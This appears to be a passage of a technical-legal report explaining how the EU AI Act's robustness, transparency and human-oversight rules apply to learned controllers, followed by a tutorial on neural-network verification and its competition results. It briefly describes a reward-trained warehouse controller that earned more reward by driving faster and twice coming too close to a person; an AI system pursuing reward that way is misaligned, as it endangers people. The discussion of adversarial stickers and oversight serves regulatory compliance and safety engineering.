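- A teenager decorates the sign with a band's logo and never thinks about shuttles. The act is deliberate, but it is not an attempt to alter the system's output, so it probably belongs under paragraph 4. Recital 76, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this by speaking of "malicious third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities.

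To test for accidents, the engineer mainly needs to know how often failures occur, while to test for attacks, the engineer needs to know whether someone could find one. Suppose one sticker design in 10,000 fools the network. A random sticker is then very unlikely to cause a failure, and a test with 500 random designs would miss the problem about 95% of the time. But an attacker with a copy of the network can search for a design that works.

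Nolte and colleagues think Article 15 requires more resilience to accidents than to attacks, because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. They explain the difference by saying that providers have more control over accidents. This explanation does not fit very well when the cause is a sticker that could have been blown into place by the wind or put there by an attacker. The provider controls neither the wind nor the attacker, and it has the same control over how its network reacts to both. Article 9 also limits both duties in the same way, and after a crash nobody may know how the sticker got there, so a provider would be unwise to rely on a lower standard for attacks.

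Nolte and colleagues also propose treating a weakness as specific to AI if it would disappear when hand-written rules replaced the model. The sticker would have no effect if the shuttle took its speed limits from a stored map by a fixed rule, so that weakness is AI-specific. Vulnerability to a stolen password is not, because the password would still let an intruder in.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act is enough

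Providers can sometimes use another law to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Under the new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk system within the scope of that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements under three conditions:

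- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet them too.
- The manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The condition on the declaration means that a manufacturer must address more than passwords and software updates. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77*, the security risk assessment should also consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The link between the two laws predates the Omnibus, and the European Parliament and Council repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible, without intending to change how the laws interact.

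The route covers neither accuracy nor robustness. A manufacturer could use it for a sticker placed by an attacker but would need separate evidence for a sticker blown there by the wind. Nolte and colleagues found that the EU's older Cybersecurity Act, under which companies can certify products, conflicts with the AI Act's division between robustness and cybersecurity because its definition of cybersecurity includes unintentional threats. The Cyber Resilience Act borrows that definition but avoids the conflict by expressly leaving the AI Act's robustness requirements untouched.

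Many autonomous systems cannot use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, marine equipment, certified aviation products and vehicles under the EU's type-approval rules. The maker of a surgical robot must therefore demonstrate compliance with paragraph 5 directly. For warehouse robots to use it, the future machinery rules would have to include a similar link, because Article 42 does not apply directly to Section B products. A networked traffic-light controller is the clearest beneficiary, although the AI Act's requirements start to apply to it on 2 December 2027, nine days before most of the Cyber Resilience Act does.

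### Is the text too vague to comply with?

Tamponi and colleagues object that Article 15 sets general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. They also argue that robustness depends on the use, the data and the type of model, so it is not a fixed property of a system. Software that reads CT scans may have to cope with a different scanner or radiation dose, while software that processes text may have to cope with typing errors. One existing technical document defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which does not help a provider choose which circumstances to test.

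Tamponi and colleagues largely accept that a single law for all AI has to leave the numbers to standards. They mainly criticize the planned standards, which they expect to be too general as well. They propose adding standards for particular fields, along with a shared collection of tests and benchmarks that providers can extend.

A company can start complying with the current text by listing foreseeable errors, choosing metrics, running tests and telling buyers the results. Schnitzer and colleagues found that only a minority of their 87 requirements directly address risks specific to AI. Most concern processes and documents, which a company can complete without a numerical limit. But the company cannot know whether its figures are good enough. Two makers of traffic-light controllers could choose different failure rates, document them with equal care and each judge the remaining risk acceptable.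 Because such makers assess their own products, neither would learn whether an authority agrees until after the sale.

Article 15 has no numbers because it leaves them to technical standards, but this is a good defence only if the standards arrive. The robustness standard is still missing, and the European Parliament and Council admit that late standards have made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission also plans further guidelines to help with compliance, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Cybersecurity does have a draft standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, though its published scope largely repeats the wording of Article 15(5).

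### Fixed tasks and open-ended agents

Even a detailed standard may not help much if a task has no right answer to measure against. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents, which pursue complex goals over many steps with little supervision. The paper argues that Article 15 suits tasks with a predetermined standard, such as recognising objects in labelled images. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single decision is clearly correct. Accuracy means little in such a case, and so does consistency, because it usually measures how much accuracy or robustness varies over time.

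Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the best fit of the three, since it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions. In one of their examples, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in 2025. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but when the same system did the same task in new surroundings, at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

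Gardhouse and colleagues still find the Act's idea of robustness too narrow, because it concentrates on technical faults, backups and biased feedback and largely leaves out agents that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended. This criticism relies rather heavily on the Act's examples. Backups are optional (providers "may" use them), and paragraph 4 expressly includes errors from interaction with people and other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves accept that it could require resilience where several agents interact.

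Their point about unintended ways of reaching a goal is stronger, and it applies to simple machines as well. The hasty warehouse controller, for example, earned a higher reward by driving further and twice coming too close to a person. It had no fault and did what its training rewarded. This is hard to call an "error" under Article 15 unless the specification includes the half-metre requirement. Article 9 covers it more easily, because injury to a person is a foreseeable risk whatever the cause. Gardhouse and colleagues also regard Article 9 as a partial corrective, but doubt that it covers harms the provider could not foresee.

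A learned controller usually falls between the two extremes. There is no single correct speed for every moment in a warehouse, but there is a minimum distance from people that an engineer can measure.

### From legal phrase to engineering question

| Phrase | Provision | What the engineer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "appropriate level" | Article 15(1) | What must stay stable, by which metric, and how much loss can this use tolerate? |
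| "perform consistently" | Article 15(1) | Over which periods and conditions do we compare results, and how much may they vary? |
| "throughout their lifecycle" | Article 15(1) | For how many years, and with how much wear, does the claim hold? |
| "as resilient as possible" | Articles 15(4), 9(4) and 9(5) | Which further safeguards are feasible, and why is the risk acceptable without them? |
| errors "within the system" | Article 15(4) | Which components can fail or mislead the controller, alone or together? |
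| errors in "the environment" | Articles 15(4) and 9(2) | Which surfaces, weather, people and other machines can we foresee? |
| "backup or fail-safe plans" | Article 15(4) | What triggers the plan, which state is safe, and could one fault disable the backup too? |
| "feedback loops" | Article 15(4) | Does the system still learn after sale, and do its actions shape the data it learns from? |
| "data poisoning" | Article 15(5) | Who can change the training data, and how would we notice? |
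| "adversarial examples" | Article 15(5) | What can an attacker change in the input, and how much do they know about the network? |
| "tested and validated" | Article 13(3)(b)(ii) | Which results support the figure in the instructions, and where do the tested conditions end? |

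## What the Act requires on explanation

In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, four articles govern most of what people can learn about a learned controller: Article 11 on documentation, Article 12 on logs, Article 13 on transparency and Article 14 on human oversight. None of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems has the heading "explainability". The four articles will apply to the warehouse vehicle only through machinery law.

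Researchers distinguish several ideas that the Act does not define. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025) reviews 58 publications on the Act and uses transparency as an umbrella term that includes explainability and interpretability. Explainability means that people learn why a system produced an output, even if they cannot follow how. Interpretability means that a person can understand the output correctly and give it a meaning. A supervisor who reads "1.2 m/s" on a screen and realises that the vehicle is slowing for somebody has interpreted the output. An explanation would add that the sensor measured 2.2 m to the nearest person.

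The distinction between explainability and transparency may matter. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) points out that explainability depends on whether a particular person has understood, whereas transparency suggests an objective property that someone could measure. Because human oversight also depends on a person, the paper assumes that the Act aims at more than a technical measurement. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) is right that the Act sets no minimum level for either, but it overstates a little in calling the Act's silence on explainability "deafening". Recital 27 uses the word, Article 13 mentions information that helps to explain an output, and Article 86 creates a right to an explanation.

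### Instructions for the deployer

Article 13(1) requires a system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The degree of transparency required depends on what the provider and the deployer need to meet their own obligations. For example, a logistics company has to monitor its vehicles, so it must be able to recognise when one performs worse than the instructions specify.

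*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), which discusses the Commission's original draft, finds that explanation in these provisions serves both to help users operate the system correctly and to help check whether the system meets the Act's other requirements. These purposes can require different material. The logistics company needs to know that dust makes the vehicle fail to detect people, while an auditor needs the test report that supports that warning.

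Most of what the deployer receives comes in the instructions for use. Apart from the performance figures, Article 13(3) requires these items that bear on explanation:

- The system's capabilities and limitations, and foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.
- "Where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that is relevant to explaining its output.
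- "Where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- The human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting the output.
- Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

The words "where applicable" limit this item to systems that can explain their outputs. Providers of those systems must describe that function, but this item does not require anyone to build one. The general duty in Article 13(1) has no such qualification, so a system without an explanation function must still produce output that deployers can interpret.

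The instructions for the small warehouse network could state its whole rule in one sentence. If a large network set the speed from camera images, the provider could only describe how the vehicle behaved in tests and where it failed. Such a description can still be useful if it is specific. A warehouse manager who reads "In dust, the camera missed 10 of 50 people" can work out that the vehicle should stay out of the sawing area, but could not learn that from "performance may vary in poor visibility".

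### The person who oversees

The deployer is usually a company, which decides whether to buy a system and where to use it. Article 14 is about the overseer, a person on shift who has to decide whether to intervene now.

Article 14(4) requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, monitor its operation, and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically, and be able to decide not to use the system, override it, and halt it in a safe state.

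The overseer must have the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the machine, such as a stop button. It can also specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as having a trained person on the warehouse floor whenever the vehicles run.

A provider cannot avoid the high-risk requirements by putting a person in charge. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Human oversight is one of the requirements a high-risk system must meet.

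### Files and logs for the assessor

Those who check the system get much more detail than the deployer does. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the technical documentation must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the training data, and what the system is designed to optimise for. It must also cover foreseeable unintended outcomes and assess what aids people need to interpret the outputs.

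The documentation for a vehicle trained by reinforcement learning would therefore state the reward. An assessor who read the reward that favoured the hasty controller could work out, before looking at any output, what kind of driving the training encouraged. The reward may be more informative than an explanation of why the vehicle drove at 1.2 m/s at 10:14.

Annex IV also requires documentation of "the relevance of the different parameters". The maker of the six-parameter network could explain each parameter, but nobody could do this for a network with millions. If the phrase covered every number that training adjusts, hardly any modern neural network could comply, so it presumably refers to the quantities that matter in the design, such as distance and floor condition.

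Annex VII sets out the Act's procedure for assessment by a notified body. The notified body can obtain full access to the training and test data where relevant and necessary. It can demand further tests, or carry out its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. Many providers will never deal with a notified body. The maker of a traffic-light controller, for example, assesses its own system, but it must keep the documentation for ten years and demonstrate compliance if an authority makes a reasoned request.

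Article 12 requires the system to be able to log what happens in use. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need for monitoring. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months in most cases.

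The warehouse vehicle could easily record everything. If its network sets a new speed 50 times a second and each entry takes 16 bytes for the time, distance and speed, an hour of driving fills about 2.9 MB. If the input were a camera image of three million numbers, at one byte each, an hour would fill 540 GB before compression. The provider of a camera-based vehicle will probably have to record selectively, for example by keeping the ten seconds before every emergency stop.

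After a collision, an investigator could use the log to tell a sensor failure from a network failure. If the log shows a distance of 30 m when the person was 1 m away, the sensor was wrong. If it shows 1 m and a command of 2 m/s, the network was wrong. The log would not show why training produced such a network, and Article 12 does not require it to.

### The person who is harmed

Article 86 gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except the critical infrastructure systems in point 2. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

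Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so it gives no right to an explanation to a person hit by a robot that is high-risk as a product under Annex I. A driver delayed by a learned traffic-light controller has no such right either, because the controller falls under a point of Annex III that Article 86 excludes. By contrast, an employee whose boss dismisses them on the basis of an AI performance rating could demand an explanation.

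The exclusion matters little for traffic delays, since a controller that makes thousands of people wait a few seconds longer makes no decision about any individual. The gap is more serious for injuries. An injured patient could at least complain to the authority under Article 85 if they had grounds to think a surgical robot infringed the Act. Article 85 does not apply to the warehouse vehicle, because machinery is now in Section B.

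Data protection law can entitle people to a fuller explanation than the Act does. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case about a refused mobile phone contract, the court held that a person can demand to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but a company might satisfy the duty by explaining how far different data would have changed the result. The right covers only automated decisions based on personal data, so it will rarely help someone injured by a robot.

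The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements but not Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk starts to apply only on 2 December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before then.

### Can a black box comply?

A *black box* is a system whose inner workings people cannot follow, even if they can see all its parameters. Most large neural networks are black boxes. Whether a provider may use one as a high-risk controller depends on how much explanation Articles 13 and 14 require.

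On the stricter reading, people must be able to get explanations of individual outputs. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) finds explainability requirements in both articles and takes the "interpretation tools and methods" in Article 14(4)(c) to mean explainable AI. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) more carefully distinguishes *global* explanations, of how a system works in general, from *local* ones, of why it produced a particular output. The explicit duties in the Commission's draft concern only global explanations. But the paper argues that an overseer who has to interpret a particular output will generally need a local one, and that a provider will probably discover this when it assesses the system's risks.

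On the other reading, good documentation, clearly stated limits and effective oversight are enough. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, take this view in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*. They conclude that the Act neither requires explainable AI nor bans black boxes, and that explainable AI techniques have limitations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) similarly reads Article 13 as requiring systems to be transparent enough to interpret, but leaving open what that means technically.

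All four papers discuss versions of the Act from before its adoption, and the final wording favours the second reading. The draft required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, which nobody can do with a large network, whereas the Act requires them to "properly understand the relevant" ones. The draft also required overseers to take account "in particular" of the system's characteristics and the available interpretation tools, but the final text mentions the tools only as an example. Article 13(3) refers to a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which implies that not every high-risk system needs that ability. The Act also lets a notified body see the model only as a last resort, which would be odd if compliance depended on understanding the inside of the network.

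The stricter reading still has some support, because Article 13(1) makes no exception for systems that are hard to interpret, and under Recital 72 deployers should be able to understand how the system works. Whether they need a reason for each output depends on what they have to do with it. If a program recommends where a surgeon should cut but gives no reason, the surgeon can only ignore the recommendation or accept it based on the program's past accuracy, and it is hard to call that correct interpretation. The supervisor of a warehouse vehicle does not need a reason for every speed, but does need to know that the vehicle slows for people, when it might fail to, and how to stop it.

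So a black-box controller can probably comply, but a black-box adviser will often need local explanations in practice. The provider would also have to show that these explanations are faithful, because a plausible but wrong one would not help anyone interpret an output "correctly". No court or authority has settled the dispute, since Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to any system yet.

### Overseeing 50 actions a second

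The warehouse vehicle's network sets a speed 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour. No supervisor could review all of these settings, and some accidents would happen even if a supervisor watched a single vehicle closely.

Suppose the sensor receives no echo and reports 30 m while a person is standing in the aisle. A working vehicle also drives at 2 m/s until it is 3 m from the person, so until then the supervisor cannot see from the vehicle's movement that anything is wrong. From that point, the vehicle needs 1.4 m to stop and must leave a gap of 0.5 m, which leaves 1.1 m to spare, or 0.55 seconds of travel. In that time the supervisor would have to notice that the vehicle is not slowing, decide that this is a fault, and press the button.

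A screen showing the measured distance would help a little. A supervisor who sees "30 m" when the person is plainly 6 m away has about 2 seconds instead of 0.55, but only if they happen to be looking at the right vehicle's screen at the right moment.

The text of Article 14 does not support the argument that fast learned controllers can never comply because people cannot "effectively" oversee a system they cannot correct in time. Oversight has to fit the system's level of autonomy, which implies that some systems will act by themselves. Article 14(5) also prohibits deployers from acting on a remote biometric identification until two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. That rule would add very little if Article 14 already required a person to review every output of every system.

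Calvano and colleagues describe two forms of control that help here. With a *human in the loop*, a person takes part in the decisions themselves. With a *human on the loop*, a person supervises the system's behaviour and can intervene. Only the second is possible at 50 actions a second, and the five abilities in Article 14(4) have to be read accordingly:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for the warehouse vehicle |
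|---|---|
| Understand limits and monitor operation | Know that wet floors lengthen braking, and receive a warning when vehicles start to pass closer to people than usual |
| Stay aware of over-reliance | Practise with staged failures, because months without an incident make it tempting to stop watching |
| Interpret the output correctly | See a message such as "slowing, person at 2.2 m" instead of a stream of speeds |
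| Disregard or override the output | Lower the top speed, close an aisle or drive the vehicle by hand |
| Stop the system safely | Press a button that brakes the vehicle and keeps it still until someone releases it |

(The message about slowing resembles something that machinery law has its own rule on, the communication of planned actions.)

A person can do all of this within seconds, minutes or days. Dangers that develop faster need an automatic safeguard. Recital 73 supports this division, since it includes built-in constraints that the system cannot override among the possible oversight measures. A system with an automatic brake still needs a human overseer, because Article 14(4) requires that people have the listed abilities. But a provider should not count the overseer as protection against the missing echo, because relying on someone to press a button within 0.55 seconds does not reduce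 that risk.

The word "effectively" also limits how much a provider can ask of one person. If a supervisor looks after 40 vehicles and each raises two alarms an hour, an alarm arrives every 45 seconds on average. The supervisor will probably start to dismiss alarms without reading them. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to assess the oversight measures, and a description of the stop button would be a thin assessment. A provider would make a more convincing one by staging failures during normal shifts, with dummies in place of people, and reporting how many the supervisors noticed and how long they took to react.

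## Specifying robustness and proving it mathematically

A proof can cover infinitely many situations at once, whereas a test run covers only one. However, the engineer has to state exactly which situations the proof covers and what must hold in all of them, and Article 15 specifies neither. Engineers usually specify either how the network's output responds to changes in its input or which states the whole machine can reach.

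### Local robustness and closed-loop safety

*Local robustness* is a property of a network at one particular input. Let f be the network, x the input and Y the set of permitted outputs. The *perturbation set* B(x) contains x and every changed version of it against which the engineer claims robustness. The network is locally robust at x if

f(x′) is in Y for every x′ in B(x)

For the warehouse vehicle, x could be a measured distance of 3.0 m. The sensor can be wrong by 0.2 m, so B(x) would run from 2.8 m to 3.2 m, and Y could contain all speeds up to 2 m/s. For networks that classify images, researchers usually let every colour value change by at most a small number ε and require the class to stay the same. With ε = 1/255, each value can move by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even this set is far too large to test exhaustively. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values,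 and if each can rise one step, fall one step or stay the same, there are 3^3072 variants, a number with 1,466 digits.

The closed-loop definition also needs a model of the machine. Let s(t) be the machine's state at step t, such as its position and speed, m(t) the measurement that the controller receives, and w(t) a disturbance such as sensor error or a gust of wind. The model g gives the next state:

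s(t + 1) = g(s(t), f(m(t)), w(t))

The system is safe up to time T if s(t) never enters the set of unsafe states before T, from every allowed starting state and under every allowed sequence of disturbances.

To prove robustness mathematically, an engineer must specify in detail what is being claimed and under which conditions. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which describes a yearly comparison of verification programs, includes a car-following example. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the claim is that for the next 5 seconds the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 s. The claim covers every start in which the gap is between 79 and 100 m, the following car drives at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the car ahead at 32 to 32.2 m/s, so it does not cover a following car that starts at 31 m/s.

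A network can be locally robust everywhere and still be unsafe when it controls the vehicle. Suppose the engineer permits any speed within 0.2 m/s of the specified one, and a network always commands 0.2 m/s too much. It meets the requirement at every distance. But at 1 m from a person, where the vehicle should stand still, it moves forward at 0.2 m/s and breaks the half-metre rule after 2.5 seconds. A network can also be safe without being locally robust. If its commanded speed jumps from 1 m/s to 2 m/s at a distance of 10 m, a tiny sensor error at that point can double its output, but the vehicle can easily stop from either speed.

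Ullrich and colleagues observe that recent AI work defines stability mainly as insensitivity to shifts in the data, while control engineers use the term for the behaviour of a dynamic system. Anyone who reads "provably robust" in a supplier's documents should therefore ask which kind of stability the supplier proved.

### Interval bounds

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove such a claim. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input for which the claim is false), or no answer if it runs out of time or its method is too imprecise to decide.

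The simplest method, interval bounds, passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network one operation at a time. The vehicle's network is v = ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 3), and d lies between 2.8 and 3.2 m:

1. The first unit receives d − 1, which lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone.
2. The second unit receives d − 3, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so the result lies between 0 and 0.2.
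3. The speed is the first result minus the second. It is at least 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 and at most 2.2 − 0 = 2.2 m/s.

The true range is 1.8 to 2.0 m/s. The interval bounds are correct, because no speed falls outside them, but they are too loose to prove that the speed never exceeds 2.0 m/s. The upper bound of 2.2 combines the first unit's result at d = 3.2 with the second unit's result at d = 3.0 or less, and d cannot have both values.

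Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network twice, which makes them attractive for large networks, but they tend to get looser with every layer. Splitting the input range into pieces tightens them only slowly. On a piece of width *b* above 3 m, interval bounds give a top speed of 2 + *b* m/s, with *b* in metres. With pieces 1 cm wide, the provable limit is therefore 2.01 m/s, and no finite number of pieces brings it down to 2.0 m/s.

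### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

*Linear relaxation* avoids this by keeping each unit's output as a formula in d. The first unit's output is exactly d − 1. The second unit's output has a kink at d = 3, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If z stands for d − 3, then for z between −0.2 and 0.2:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 0.1

The lower line is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. Subtracting the upper line from d − 1 gives a speed of at least d/2 + 0.4, which is 1.8 m/s at d = 2.8, and this lower bound is exact. The upper bound depends on α. With α = 0 it is d − 1, which reaches 2.2 m/s and is no better than before. With α = 1 the terms in d cancel, and the bound is (d − 1) − (d − 3) = 2 m/s.

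Good verifiers search for the best slopes automatically. One of them, α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won the latest competition for such programs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Other programs enclose the outputs in many-sided shapes, which can also record how the units depend on one another.

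In larger networks, even the best slopes often leave a gap. The verifier then uses *branch and bound*: it divides the problem into cases, bounds each case, and divides again only those it could not prove. For the vehicle, the natural place to divide is where the second unit switches on:

- From 2.8 to 3.0 m the second unit is off, so v = d − 1, which lies between 1.8 and 2.0 m/s.
- From 3.0 to 3.2 m it is on, so v = (d − 1) − (d − 3) = 2.0 m/s.

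Together the cases give exactly 1.8 to 2.0 m/s, whatever slope the verifier started with.

Each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such units allow more than a billion. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient on every network. In practice, a verifier can often use good bounds to settle a case long before dividing it completely. A well-known set of 45 networks, each with 300 units, produces turning advice for aircraft to avoid collisions. In the first attempts to check 186 claims about these networks, individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 claims with a limit of 116 seconds per claim.

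### Reachability analysis

To prove a closed-loop claim, the verifier has to track the machine's possible states over time. *Reachability analysis* begins with the set of all allowed starting states, bounds the controller's outputs for that set, and uses the machine model to enclose every state that could follow. It repeats these steps until time T. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the claim holds.

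Take a simplified warehouse vehicle that adopts each new speed immediately and receives one every 0.1 s. It starts between 2.4 and 2.6 m from a person, and the sensor error can take any value up to 0.2 m at every step. In the first step the sensor reads between 2.2 and 2.8 m, so the speed lies between 1.2 and 1.8 m/s. Plain interval bounds subtract the longest possible movement from the shortest distance and the shortest movement from the longest distance, which gives 2.22 to 2.48 m. The true range is 2.24 to 2.46 m, because a vehicle that starts closer also drives more slowly. The difference is small, but it feeds into the next step:

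| Time | True range of distances | Range from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.40 to 2.60 m | 2.40 to 2.60 m |
| 0.4 s | 1.85 to 2.12 m | 1.74 to 2.22 m |
| 0.8 s | 1.49 to 1.80 m | 1.20 to 2.09 m |
| 1.4 s | 1.17 to 1.52 m | 0.43 to 2.09 m |

After 1.4 s the computed range includes distances below half a metre, so the proof fails, even though the vehicle never comes closer than 0.8 m. More advanced reachability tools limit the growth of this range by recording how speed depends on distance, or by splitting the starting set and following each piece separately.

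An engineer can sometimes avoid stepping through time by finding an *invariant*, a condition that each step preserves. For the simplified vehicle, being at least 0.8 m away is an invariant. If the true distance D is at least 0.8 m, the sensor reads at most D + 0.2, so the speed is at most D − 0.8. In 0.1 s the vehicle covers at most a tenth of its distance to the 0.8 m mark, so it never crosses that mark. This argument covers all later times, whereas the table stops at 1.4 s.

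The real vehicle has a reaction time and limited brakes, so its proof uses the stopping distance. At a measured distance d, the person may be only d − 0.2 m away, and the vehicle must stop 0.5 m short of them. The network's speed is safe if

0.2v + v²/4 ≤ d − 0.7

Between 1 m and 3 m the network sets v = d − 1, so the right-hand side equals v + 0.3. The spare distance is then 0.3 + 0.8v − v²/4. This curve bends downwards, so its lowest value is at one of the ends. The spare distance is 0.3 m at v = 0 and 0.9 m at v = 2. Beyond 3 m the vehicle needs 1.4 m to stop and has at least 2.3 m. It can therefore stop in time for a stationary person at every measured distance of 1 m or more, provided it is going no faster than the network's latest command.

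### How far verifiers get with single networks

VNN-COMP gives each verifier a network, a claim to check about it and a time limit, on rented computers of equal cost. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 such tasks on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 claims (59%) and refuting 1,182 (35%) with counterexamples, which count as much as proofs.

The results vary greatly between tasks. The table uses the best tool's result on each, and some time limits are averages:

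| Task | Parameters per network | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 | about 30 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor objects seen by a slightly moved camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 3.5 min | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
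| Photographs with altered pixels | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is not the main obstacle to proving robustness. The largest network has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller, but no tool proved any claim about them. Those claims allow every pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, and in 36 of the 45 tasks the network misclassifies at least one altered image within that range.

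None of these shares predicts how a provider's own network would fare, because the people who propose tasks often remove the easy ones and because networks differ in how easy they are to verify. Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but accuracy may suffer. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks of this kind on a standard set of small photographs. One network trained for changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved the answer robust for 66.0%. When the training and proofs covered changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. A maker of a camera-based vehicle would find it hard to defend 57% as an appropriate level of accuracy.

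Like other software, verifiers contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and another tool 94 times. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is discovered only if somebody finds a counterexample. On one group of 200 tasks, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123. The proposers had removed nearly all tasks for which they could find counterexamples, so the competition results are not enough to determine whether ACT was better or mistaken. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that an independent program can check. Until verifiers do this, a provider would be wise to run a second one.

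Cost should be less of a problem than it used to be. A simple program built as a baseline settled 46% of the tasks. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 92% without a wrong answer. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude Code write it.

### How far they get with controllers in the loop

Closed-loop proofs are much further behind. Sasaki and colleagues report a comparison of four tools on controllers with at most 1,000 units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The tools attempted 12 problems, split into 23 cases, and together settled 21 of the cases by finding either a proof or a violation.

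All the tools proved the car-following claim, in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. It was harder to prove that a drone with 12 state variables reaches a set height and stays there for the rest of a 5-second period. One tool proved this in 33 seconds. Another needed almost an hour and divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces. A third succeeded only after shrinking the range of every uncertain starting value to a hundredth of its original width.

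In the first of the two open cases, a controller balances a pole on a cart. It sets a new action every 0.02 s, so a proof covering 10 seconds needs 500 steps, and each step can loosen the enclosure. One tool proved the claim for a starting set reduced to 40% of its width in every dimension. In the second case, a spacecraft approaches another and must respect a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. Simulations look fine, but one tool's enclosure grew uncontrollably, and another tool proved the claim for only half the range of starting speeds.

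Training can also make a large difference here. Two controllers with the same architecture steer a small robot around an obstacle. The developers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of possible states instead of single states. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to complete the proof for the first controller and 2.3 seconds for the second. A provider who wants a closed-loop proof should therefore plan for it before training starts.

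An engineer can also use the stronger single-network verifiers by building the machine model into the network and checking an invariant as a claim about one step. VNN-COMP has tasks of this kind with two to six state variables, and three tools settled all 12 of them. The drone example in the first row of the table uses a similar method, but its machine model is itself a small neural network that imitates the physics, so the proof applies to that network rather than to the physics itself.

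### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large to analyse, *randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. It builds a new classifier that runs the network on many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise added to every pixel value, and returns the most frequent class. The method uses only the network's outputs.

A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change the vote by much. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning class with probability at least p (more than one half), then no change smaller than

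R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is a Euclidean distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers.

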